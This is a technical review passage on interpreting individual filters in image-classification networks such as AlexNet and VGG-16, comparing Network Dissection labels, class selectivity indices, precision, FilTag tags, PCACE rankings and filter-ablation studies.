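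Even in a narrow layer, several filters often detect the same concept. *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a results page from the researchers' laboratory, MIT CSAIL, covers the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, at a late training snapshot. In that layer, 99 of the 256 filters (39%) are concept detectors, but they detect only 61 distinct concepts. MIT CSAIL's slides on the method give a similar example for objects alone, where 81 of 256 filters detect 40 different objects and two of those filters detect mountains.

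### Scenes, objects and the missing dog breeds

Networks trained on the scene dataset Places had more distinct detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. According to MIT CSAIL's *Network Dissection* website, the 365-category version of Places produced the most, followed by the 205-category version and then ImageNet. Bau and colleagues attribute this to scenes being made up of objects. A kitchen contains a stove, a sink and cabinets, so detecting each of them helps a network recognise kitchens.

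When Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365, 139 of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer kept their labels. Others changed in ways that suited the new task. A white-dog detector became a waterfall detector, and two other dog detectors came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. Training on Places365 first and then on ImageNet turned several filters into dog detectors.

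The filters of the ImageNet VGG-16 may still be no less specialised than those of its Places365 counterpart. Broden labels both huskies and pugs as "dog", so ten filters that each responded to a different breed would raise the count by one at most. They might not raise it at all, because a filter that marks only huskies misses most of the pixels labelled "dog" and may stay below the 0.04 threshold. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the example of a filter for the legs of wooden stools, which would score poorly as a detector of chairs. The problem is serious for an ImageNet network because many of the classes are breeds and species, so the filters most specific to one class are among those that Network Dissection is most likely to miss.

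Other training details also change the number of detectors. Without dropout, a technique that switches off random outputs during training, a scene-trained AlexNet had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Different random starting weights made little difference. Batch normalisation significantly reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. The two versions of VGG-16 in common use, with and without batch normalisation, may therefore differ in how many nameable filters they have. But ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 both use batch normalisation and rank highest, so other factors can outweigh the effect seen in AlexNet.

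### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues had raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk check the labels for an AlexNet trained on scenes. For each filter, the raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the filters for an earlier study.

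| Layer of AlexNet | Filters that people could describe | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages cover only the filters that people could describe. At conv5, 71% of 194 is about 138, so the automatic label was convincing for roughly half of the layer's 256 filters. In the lower layers, the automatic labels often failed because Broden has few names for the simple patterns there. Some disagreements are more about wording than substance. For example, a person described one filter in the fourth layer as "horizontal lines", while its automatic label was "crosswalk".

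At conv5, raters accepted 75% of the object labels but only 39% of the texture labels. No similar check covered VGG-16, and its smaller filters and deeper stack might produce a different mix of good and bad labels. The test also shares a weakness with the method, since the raters saw only the patches that activated each filter most.

### Rotating the filters

Even if the labels are accurate, single filters may not be special. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, an earlier paper by Szegedy and others, claimed that random combinations of high-level filters are as meaningful as the filters themselves. If so, it would be somewhat arbitrary to ask what a particular conv5_3 filter detects rather than what a combination of filters detects.

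Bau and colleagues tested this by rotation. At each position, the 256 filters of AlexNet's last convolutional layer give 256 activations. A rotation replaces these with 256 new values, each a weighted sum of the old ones. With only two filters and activations of 3 and 4, one possible rotation gives

0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 and −0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 1.4

The rotation loses no information, because the opposite rotation restores the 3 and the 4. A network that applied the opposite rotation before the next layer would make the same predictions. If meaning were spread evenly over all directions, the new values would match as many concepts as the old ones.

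Randomly rotating all 256 filters in an AlexNet trained on Places205 reduced the number of distinct concepts they detected by 80%. The number fell gradually as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet. The count dropped in both, though by less on ImageNet, where it was lower to begin with. They also retrained the fully connected layers, reaching 51.7% accuracy on rotated outputs and 51.9% on unrotated ones, so a network can classify about equally well when its individual outputs match far fewer concepts.

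This is good evidence that training aligns concepts with single filters more than chance would. The rotated network is also a control for the lenient threshold. In the fourth layer of a fully rotated AlexNet, MIT CSAIL's *49/384 units covering 17 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists 49 random mixtures as concept detectors, many of them for the texture "grid". About one in eight mixtures passed the threshold, which suggests that some of the detectors in ordinary networks also pass by chance.

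Random mixtures are a weak comparison, however, because a combination chosen to match a concept might do better than any single filter. Researchers have since looked for such combinations, including in VGG-16, as in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025). The rotation test also provides no direct evidence about VGG-16, because Bau and Zhou's groups ran it only on AlexNet.

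### Wheels, heads and feet

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari reached a more cautious conclusion in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), a year before Network Dissection. They tested whether filters could find labelled parts of objects in photographs, such as bicycle wheels and horse legs. They scored each filter by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a detector finds most instances of a part with few false alarms. To count, a detected box had to reach an IoU of 0.4 with the correct box, ten times the threshold in Network Dissection.

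Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues made it much easier for the filters to score well. They cropped the photographs to the object, used images from the network's own training set, and trained a separate program to adjust the position and size of each box. This adjustment raised the average score of the best filter for each part in AlexNet's last convolutional layer from only 6.1 to 19.0. They also used a search program to choose the best combination of filters for each part, which raised the average to 24.2.

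Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts scored above 30, their standard for saying that a detector had emerged. These were mostly large parts, such as torsos, or parts that help identify the object, such as wheels. A single filter detected a person's head, scoring 58.2. No combination of filters scored above 3 for a person's foot.

Some of the success comes from the box program rather than the filters. A single filter in AlexNet's first layer, which can respond only to edges and colours, scored 48.7 for the torso of a horse. In a photograph cropped to a horse, the torso is nearly always a large region in the middle, so the box program could learn to put a box there whatever the filter responded to. The figure of 34 parts may therefore be too high.

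They then compared AlexNet with VGG-16. These are the average scores for the best combinations, with the AlexNet layer in each column followed by the one in VGG-16:

| Network and training | conv3 / conv3_3 | conv4 / conv4_3 | conv5 / conv5_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet, then object detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
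| VGG-16, ImageNet, then object detection | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |

With ImageNet training alone, VGG-16 scored slightly lower than AlexNet, although the search program had twice as many filters to choose from at conv5_3. VGG-16 moved ahead only after further training to draw boxes around objects. The often-repeated statement that parts emerge more in VGG-16 than in AlexNet is about the version with this further training, not the ImageNet classifier.

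Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the retrained VGG-16's lead to its better performance. That is hard to reconcile with the first two rows, since the ImageNet VGG-16 is also a much better classifier than AlexNet. The table shows only that training on boxes helped VGG-16 more than AlexNet, by 4.0 points compared with 1.0. The low score at conv3_3 is easier to explain, because VGG-16 has six more convolutional layers above it and can form its part detectors later.

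The last row is the reverse of what Bau and colleagues found. In their study, AlexNet's filters detected more distinct concepts when it was trained on scenes than when it was trained on ImageNet. In the part study, the scene-trained filters were worse at locating parts of animals and vehicles. The two results are compatible because how nameable a network's filters appear depends on the list of names. Broden contains hundreds of scenes and hundreds of objects found in them, while the part study used 16 kinds of object, nearly all of them animals, vehicles or household things.

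### From the ten strongest images to all of them

In the second half of their study, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues asked people to name what the filters detect, instead of using the fixed list. For each of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet retrained on boxes, and for each of the 16 kinds of object, an annotator saw the ten images of that object that activated the filter most strongly. The annotator could name a concept if the highlighted areas showed the same thing in at least seven of the images.

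On average, 7% of the filters responded to a part of the object, 3% to background such as grass or road, and 10% to something else, often a colour or texture. For 78%, the annotators saw no common concept. The first three percentages are low partly because the annotators considered one kind of object at a time, so a good detector for dog ears would count as meaningless on photographs of buses.

Some filters got different names depending on the kind of object in the photograph. One responded to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats. Perhaps it detects something that all three share but people have no word for, such as a dark shape where an object meets the ground. Network Dissection would give this filter at most one label, and anyone reading that label would take it for a wheel detector or a leg detector.

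The annotators judged that 59 of the 105 labelled parts had a filter, compared with 34 by average precision. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of images. The annotators judged each filter by ten strong responses per object, whereas average precision covers every instance of the part and every false alarm. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suspect that, for the same reason, earlier work such as Zeiler and Fergus's overstated how well filters match parts.

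Network Dissection is only partly open to this objection. It covers the whole dataset and penalises false alarms among the strongest 0.5% of activations, but doesn't count weaker ones. Zhou and colleagues tested other cut-offs on AlexNet. When they kept more activations, the labels shifted to general colours and textures. A filter labelled "painting" and another labelled "horse" both became detectors of the colour brown. They prefer the strict cut-off because it shows how the two filters differ. That is reasonable for finding specialised responses, but the next layer also receives the weaker activations, and for most images "brown" may better describe what those filters pass on.

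Nameable filters seem to matter more than others for recognition. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set each filter's output to zero and measured how far the score for the correct object fell. On average, nine filters per object had an especially large effect, and 40% of these responded to a part, compared with 7% of all filters. Removing the nine together lowered the average score of 69.2 by 48.6 points, while removing the other 247 lowered it by 28.8. This network had only 20 kinds of object to detect, so it had many more filters per class than an ImageNet network. Bau and others later ran similar ablations on a VGG-16 trained on scenes.

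### Labels without outlines

Outlining objects is slow, which limits the size of a vocabulary like Broden's. *CLIP dissect*, a later labelling program, needs no outlines. It uses CLIP to score how well each of many images fits each word on a list, then looks for the word whose scores across the images most closely match the filter's activations. The program comes with word lists whose names give their sizes as 3,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words.

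A longer list allows more specific labels, perhaps including breeds, but the method is less precise about location. Broden's outlines can separate a cow from the grass behind it, but CLIP scores the whole photograph, so a filter for grass might be labeled "cow" if most of the images with grass also contain cows. The published labels are for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The program's files list them beside labels from Network Dissection and from MILAN, which generates a short phrase for each filter, so readers can compare the three methods on the same network.

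### Are newer networks easier to understand?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tests whether people understand a filter without needing a word for what it detects. A participant sees nine images that activate the filter strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chooses which of two new photographs activates it more. Someone who understands the filter should choose correctly, while someone guessing would be right 50% of the time.

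Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine models, from GoogLeNet through ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 to ConvNeXt and vision transformers, but did not include AlexNet or a VGG. They drew 84 filters (or similar units, in the transformers) at random from each model and had 30 people judge each one. With real photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time, the score expected if they had understood the filter in 60% of cases and guessed in the rest.

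None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did somewhat worse. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million did not help. Generated images were less useful than photographs for every model where Zimmermann and colleagues tested both. Generated images helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, but photographs still worked better.

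The human test and Network Dissection measure different things, so their results can differ without conflicting. Network Dissection ranked ResNet and DenseNet well above GoogLeNet by counting how many concepts a whole layer covers, which favours wide layers. The human test measures how understandable a typical filter is, and draws filters from many layers. A network can gain concepts by adding filters without any single filter becoming clearer. The human test is therefore more relevant to whether a particular conv5_3 filter has a clear meaning, but it doesn't show where VGG-16 would rank.

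Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 filters would cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing the 4,224 filters of VGG-16 would cost about $15,000 and need some 127,000 answers. They published their data so that others could develop automatic scores that predict human performance.

They also made the task harder for two versions of ResNet-50. Participants had to recognise a photograph from the 99th percentile of activation in ImageNet instead of the most strongly activating one. Performance dropped sharply, and it was close to guessing when the examples were generated images. Filters that people understood well in the easy test were not reliably understandable in the harder one.

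Participants may have had to guess even when they understood a filter, because each ImageNet class makes up only about one photograph in 1,000. If a filter responded only to huskies, a photograph from the 99th percentile would almost certainly show something else. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for filters with such a separate group of strong responses, but found that activations tapered off smoothly. This is evidence against class-specific filters in those networks, although a group of one image in a thousand would be easy to miss in a distribution of that size.

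## Measuring which classes a filter responds to (from 2018)

Every ImageNet photograph has a class label, so one can measure how selectively a filter responds to classes without asking anyone to name what it detects. A program runs the network on photographs of every class, records the filter's activations and compares them between classes. The comparison produces a score for how selective the filter is for a class, such as dogs. There are several ways to calculate this score, and they can give opposite results for the same filter.

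### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure that neuroscientists use for brain cells. For each photograph, they averaged the filter's activations over the whole feature map, then averaged the results for each class. If μ_max is the highest class mean and μ_rest is the mean for all the other classes, the class selectivity index is

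(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A filter with a mean activation of 0.9 for huskies and 0.3 for all other classes scores (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. The index depends only on the ratio of the two means, so every filter that scores 0.5 responds three times as strongly to its top class as to the rest on average. At 0.8, the response is nine times as strong. A filter that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

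When a dataset has many classes, a filter can have a high index even if it responds to several of them. Suppose a filter responds equally to five classes and not at all to the others. It scores 0.38 in a network with ten classes but 0.99 in one with 1,000, because the four other active classes hardly affect the mean of the remaining 999. Even a filter that responded equally to 100 dog breeds, and only to those, would score 0.82 on ImageNet. The index therefore cannot be compared directly between datasets. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports a mean index of 0.35 for a network similar to VGG-16, but this figure applies to the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

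Morcos and colleagues also point out that a filter with a little information about every class gets a low index, so they calculated mutual information as well. This measures how much a filter's activation reveals about an image's class, whichever class it is. They did not test a VGG, but in an 11-layer CIFAR-10 network, batch normalisation lowered the filters' class selectivity and raised their mutual information.

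The name can also cause confusion because *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) had already defined a "class selectivity index". That index also runs from 0 to 1, but it uses only the labels of the images that activate a filter most, weighted by activation.

### Precision

Precision is the share of a filter's top images that belong to one class. The measure comes from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), which used two AlexNet-type networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on scenes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the 60 images that activated a filter most, cropped to the relevant region. They named a common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. If 50 of the 60 showed a lamp, the filter had a precision of 0.83 for "lamp". About 60% of the filters in each layer scored above 0.75, but the theme could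 be a colour or a texture as well as an object.

Researchers still judge filters by their top images, sometimes with an AI model instead of the workers. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives GPT-5.4 a sheet of these images with heat maps and asks whether a single visual feature explains them all.

Precision and the class selectivity index can give very different results. For example, with ten classes of 100 images each, a filter might have an activation of 1 for ten of the cat images and 0 for everything else. Its mean activation is 0.1 for cats and 0 for the rest, so its index is 0.1/0.1 = 1, the highest possible, even though it doesn't respond to 90% of the cat images. Only ten of its top 60 images activate it. If the program fills the other 50 places at random, about five more will be cats, and the precision will be around 0.24.

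A filter might have an activation of 0.9 for every cat and 0.8 for every other image. Its top 60 images are then all cats, so its precision is 1, but its index is 0.1/1.7 ≈ 0.06. A later layer could recognise cats from this filter by subtracting a constant.

### Faces in a network without a face class

*Representation of categories in filters of deep neural networks* (Malakhova, 2018) looked for category-selective filters in VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. Malakhova collected 300 images from the internet in four categories: faces, cars, dogs and "i-see-faces", which are objects or clouds that happen to look like a face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, and she wanted to know whether the network had filters for them anyway.

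For each image, she took the highest activation in a filter's feature map, then rescaled these values so that the filter's lowest was 0 and its highest was 1. A filter's selectivity for a category is that category's share of the sum of these rescaled values. If a filter's rescaled activations add up to 30 for faces, 10 for dogs and 5 for each of the other two categories, its selectivity for faces is 30/50 = 0.6.

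Malakhova found fewer face-selective filters than dog-selective ones, which is unsurprising because ImageNet includes many dog breeds. Many filters in the lower layers were selective for cars or face-like objects. Most of the face-selective units were in the fully connected layers, but category-selective filters were also common from conv4_3 to conv5_3.

The counts and proportions are hard to interpret because the paper gives a selectivity threshold of 0.01. With four categories of equal size, a filter that responds equally to all of them scores 0.25 for each, so the rule as written would count nearly every active filter as selective for all four. The printed threshold may be a mistake, or the program may have applied a further condition.

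Malakhova also states that the categories need not be the same size. However, a category with more images contributes more to the total, so if half the images were faces, a filter that responded equally to every image would score 0.5 for faces.

VGG-16 could still plausibly have filters that respond to faces. Many ImageNet photographs contain people, and Caron and colleagues found apparent face filters in a VGG-16 trained without labels. But four categories are too few to distinguish a filter for faces from one for skin or hair.

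### FilTag: class names as labels for filters

*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters* (Nguyen, Hagenmayer and colleagues, 2022) labels the filters of the ImageNet VGG-16 with class names. Its method, FilTag, uses 80% of the labelled photographs to assign the tags and keeps the rest for testing. It rescales the activations in each layer to between 0 and 1, so that photographs with high activations overall don't count more than others. It then averages each filter's activations over the feature map and over all photographs of a class. The class name is assigned to the k filters in the layer with the highest averages, or to the top q per cent.

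With k = 1, each class tags only its most active filter in a layer. These are some of the results for the last convolutional layer:

| Filter | Tags | What Nguyen and colleagues think it detects |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | table lamp, yurt, lampshade | a trapezoid |
| 150 | cannon | features specific to cannons |
| 288 | goldfinch, toucan, European fire salamander | a black and yellow pattern |
| 437 | Rhodesian ridgeback, bloodhound, redbone | the ears of brown dogs |

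A lampshade and a yurt have little in common besides their shape, so the two tags together suggest a feature that neither would alone. Nguyen and colleagues checked 100 filters by hand and judged that the tags had something in common for 88% of them.

A filter with only one tag isn't necessarily specific to that class. Nguyen and colleagues call filter 150 specific to cannons because it has no other tag. But a FilTag tag means only that, on average, no other filter in the layer responds more strongly to that class. Filter 150 could be the second most active filter for a hundred other classes, or even respond more strongly to one of them than to cannons, and still have no other tag. The class selectivity index instead compares a single filter's responses to different classes.

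To test the tags, the researchers checked whether a photograph activates filters tagged with its class. They took the photograph's most active filters, found the n most common tags on them, and counted a hit if the photograph's class was among those tags. With q = 25% and n = 50, the hit rate was 80%, compared with 5% for 50 tags chosen at random. The rate was highest for shoji (Japanese paper screens), at 98.47%, and was about 98% for slot machines and odometers. VGG-16 also classifies these three well, and the classes with the lowest hit rates, such as spatula and bucket, are among those it classifies worst.

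The test is good evidence that the pattern of active filters contains information about the class. It is much weaker evidence about single filters, because at q = 25% each class is assigned to a quarter of the filters in every layer, so the average filter is tagged with 250 classes. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that more tags make a filter harder to interpret, so the tags are least informative at the setting with the best hit rate.

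Nguyen and colleagues also used the tags to explain errors. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a mortarboard "academic gown", with a probability of 83.8%, against 16.2% for "mortarboard". The photograph showed both objects, and filters with each tag were active. VGG-16 also labelled an old computer, seen from the side, "cash machine", with a probability of 99%. The most common tag among the active filters was "cash machine", followed by "screen" and "CD player". They suggest that ImageNet has too few old computers photographed from that angle. That may be right, but the tags add little to what the wrong label already shows. Retraining the network with more such photographs would test the explanation.

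### PCACE: ranking filters for one class

VGG-16 has too many filters to study them all closely, so *PCACE* (Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman, 2021) offers a way to choose among them. It ranks the filters in each layer by how closely their activations are related to one class score. The paper demonstrates this on the ImageNet VGG-16 with 300 photographs for each class studied, including "Egyptian cat".

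For each photograph, the program records a filter's entire feature map and the score for the correct class before the softmax. At conv5_3 that gives 196 activations and one score per photograph. Principal component analysis (PCA) then condenses the activations into fewer values that keep as much of their variation as possible. The last step, alternating conditional expectation (ACE), fits the model

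Θ(Y) = α + Σ φ_i(X_i) + ε

Here Y is the class score, the X_i are the condensed activations, α is a constant and ε is the error. ACE adjusts the functions Θ and φ_i in turn until the two sides match as closely as possible. Because these functions can be nonlinear, ACE can detect relations that ordinary correlation would miss, such as a score that is high when an activation is either very low or very high. The result is a correlation between 0 and 1.

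For "Egyptian cat", the highest value was below 0.32 in the first convolutional layer and above 0.65 in conv5_3, although the deeper layers also had some of the lowest values. Casacuberta and colleagues could then generate images for only the top five filters in each of the 13 layers, or 65 of the 4,224 filters. Since ACE fits the curves that give the highest correlation, part of each value may be due to chance. Repeating the calculation with shuffled class scores would show how much.

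The top filters mostly responded to edges or to objects in the photograph other than the cat. Casacuberta and colleagues saw the same in ResNet-18. In that network's first layer, the filter with the second-highest value for "Egyptian cat" highlighted the objects next to the cat, while a filter that highlighted the cat ranked last.

This is less surprising given that all 300 photographs show an Egyptian cat. A filter that responded equally strongly to all of them would be an excellent cat detector, but it would rank near the bottom because its activation would not vary with the cat score. PCACE finds filters that distinguish high-scoring photographs from low-scoring ones, and the background may well differ between them.

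Casacuberta and colleagues also describe many of these filters as object detectors, but that description is doubtful for the lowest layers. A filter in the first layer of ResNet-18 covers only 7×7 pixels. It can respond to an edge or a colour that the neighbouring objects happen to have, but it cannot recognise the objects.

### Are there object detectors in the hidden layers?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to the same filters. They worked mostly on AlexNet trained on ImageNet, analysing 233 filters in the last convolutional layer and almost 5,000 outputs of the first two fully connected layers. They used the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly.

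The class selectivity index suggested that many of the network's outputs were specialised for one class. In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 outputs analysed had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. In the last convolutional layer, the filter with the highest index, 0.75, had a precision of 0.05, and the filter with the highest precision, 0.77, had an index of 0.55. The mean index in that layer was also nearly as high for a filter's second-best class (0.46) as for its best (0.49).

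One output in the first fully connected layer did well on both measures. Its index for monarch butterflies was 0.92, and 59 of its top 60 images were monarchs. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the dataset, and 72 others did not activate the output at all. Gale and colleagues then looked for the threshold that best separated monarchs from other images. Most of the monarchs were above that threshold, but about 99% of the images above it were not monarchs.

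That figure is less bad than it sounds, because only about one photograph in 580 shows a monarch. If an output responded to 90% of monarchs and only 8% of other images, 98% of its responses would still be false alarms. It would be useless as a butterfly detector on its own, but a later layer could combine it with other outputs as evidence.

Gale and colleagues also showed people panels of 100 generated images for each filter and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. For the last convolutional layer, at least 80% of viewers said yes for only 4.3% of the filters, compared with 59.3% of the class outputs. For those filters, the object people named never matched the class with the highest selectivity index. In one case, people saw dogs, but the class with the highest index was "monitor".

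Their VGG-16 results come from the version trained on Places365, not ImageNet. They took the seven conv5_3 filters that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" and tested them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. Here precision is the share of a filter's top 100 images that show buses, and the index compares buses with everything else.

| conv5_3 filter | Network Dissection score (IoU) | Buses that activate it | Other images that activate it | Class selectivity index | Precision |
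|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 99% | 49% | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 191 | 0.15 | 99% | 64% | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 333 | 0.08 | 99% | 71% | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 145 | 0.07 | 97% | 62% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 113 | 0.06 | 97% | 41% | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 443 | 0.04 | 95% | 38% | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 131 | 0.04 | 94% | 22% | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The index is about the same for the best and the worst of these filters, but precision falls from 0.53 to 0.08. None reaches the precision of 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues required in 2014. Gale and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they concede that this depends on the definition of a detector.

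These filters fail as bus detectors if a detector has to find most buses and reject most other things. But buses make up only 0.3% of the images, so even a precision of 0.08 is about 27 times what chance would give. The test was also somewhat unfair to VGG-16, because the network was trained to recognise streets and bus stations, which hardly requires telling buses from trams or lorries. The filters respond more to buses than to most other things, so neither "bus detector" nor "not selective" describes them well.

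### Measures that fail simple tests

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring how well a description fits a filter or similar unit. They took a description that fitted and either removed half of its labels at random, which made it too narrow, or added as many wrong labels as it had right ones, which made it too broad. A sound measure should score the altered description lower.

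Making a description too broad never lowers the share of a filter's top images that fit it. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this share "recall", but Gale and colleagues call it "precision".) Suppose a filter responds to cats and dogs but not to bears or monkeys. All its top images fit both "pet" and "animal", so the two descriptions score equally.

The difference between a filter's mean activation with and without the concept had the opposite problem, falling in only 60% of cases when the description became too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues did not test the class selectivity index, but it compares the same two means, so it probably shares this weakness. An example is a filter for 100 dog breeds that scores 0.82 for "husky", which is too narrow a description.

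Five measures passed both tests, including the IoU that Network Dissection uses and the ordinary correlation between activations and labels over all images. Correlation was also the best at matching units of known function, such as class outputs, with their correct descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues got these results on several vision and language models. Their advice would be easy to apply to VGG-16 because ImageNet already provides the labels.

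Even a sound measure of this kind shows what a filter responds to, not how the network uses the response. Setting all the weights leading out of filter 20 in conv5_3 to zero would remove its influence on the class scores but leave its class selectivity index, precision and FilTag tags unchanged. The filter could even keep a high PCACE rank, because other filters that respond to the same things would still affect the score. Grad-CAM's weight for the filter would drop to zero, because it depends on the layers above.

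## Removing or suppressing class-specific filters (from 2018)

Ablating a filter, which means setting its output to zero, directly tests whether the network uses it. If a network recognises a class through the filters that respond to that class, removing highly selective filters should harm performance more than removing others. The first results mostly showed no such difference, and researchers then disagreed about whether selective filters matter.

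### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues removed filters one at a time from an 11-layer CIFAR-10 network and from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They also removed single hidden units from a small fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits. For each removal, they compared the rise in overall error with the class selectivity index of the filter or unit.

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that removing a more selective filter always does more damage, and −1 would mean that it always does less. The correlation was 0.095 for the digit network, which is close to zero, and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where removing a more selective filter tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. In ResNet-50, selective filters were no more important than the rest. Mutual information,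 which also counts small amounts of information about many classes, predicted importance no better.

Morcos and colleagues also removed growing numbers of filters in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy after fewer removals than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, the five that did best on new images withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective filters might even harm a network, and that studying such filters or generating images for them could be misleading.

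Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, pointed out that analyzing filters from different layers together can reverse the relationship between selectivity and importance found within each layer, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose that two filters in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and that removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 5 points, respectively. Two filters in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. In each layer the more selective filter matters more, but across all four filters, higher selectivity tends to go with lower importance.

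Amjad and colleagues tested whether selectivity indicates importance in fully connected networks that classify digits, clothes and CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained at least 35 copies of each network. They removed hidden outputs cumulatively, starting with either the most or the least selective, because removing a single output often has no visible effect. Across the whole network, selectivity was again a poor indicator of importance. Within a single layer, however, more selective outputs mattered more, at least in networks with ReLUs.

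This explains only part of what Morcos and colleagues found, because they also looked at each layer separately and still found no relation in the later layers of their convolutional networks. Convolutional filters may behave differently from the outputs of a fully connected layer, or the difference may come from removing filters one at a time instead of in groups.

### Accuracy class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied more directly in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They argued that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the mean of the class accuracies. In a network with 365 classes, reducing one class's accuracy to zero therefore lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points.

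A well-known example is filter 115 in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, which responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 points for "bedroom". Together, these two losses account for only about 0.1 points of overall accuracy. Removing another filter in a scene-trained AlexNet, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points.

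The classes damaged by removing a filter are not always related in meaning. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a filter that responds to lettering on a white background hurt classification of "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". A list of damaged classes can therefore help identify what a filter detects, even if the filter is not specific to any of them.

In the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, removing any one of more than half of the filters lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, while overall accuracy never fell by as much as 1 point. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect somewhat, because each class had 200 test images and accuracy on some class will fall slightly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random mixtures of filters, using the rotation described earlier. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18,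 removing an individual filter reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a mixture did.

Removing several filters that matter to the same class has a larger effect. For each scene, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever filter lowered accuracy on that scene the most. Removing five filters lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen filters made almost no difference.

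Zhou and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that selective filters matter less to overall accuracy. But they also found that the more selective a filter was, the more its removal lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class. Both results can be true of the same filter, because one concerns accuracy across all classes and the other concerns accuracy on a single class.

Even so, a filter's selectivity only partly predicts which class will be harmed most by removing it. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this class from the filter's selectivity for each of the 365 scenes. They used filters from three AlexNets for training and filters from two others for testing. The classifier was right for 38% of the test filters, which is far better than guessing.

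Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, had already proposed the same measure for a different purpose. They were pruning AlexNet, which means permanently removing filters to make the network smaller. Their index for filter i in layer L and class c is

CAR^c(i, L) = accuracy on class c with the filter − accuracy on class c without it

Classification accuracy reduction (CAR) is negative when the network recognises a class better without the filter. For one filter in AlexNet's fifth layer, the classes with the highest values included "steep arch bridge" and "soup bowl", which share a smooth curve. The filter's top patches showed such curves. Another filter mattered most for recognising long, thin objects such as oboes and banjos. Abbasi-Asl and Yu showed only three filters, chosen from the most important in the layer, and matched the classes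 to the patches by eye.

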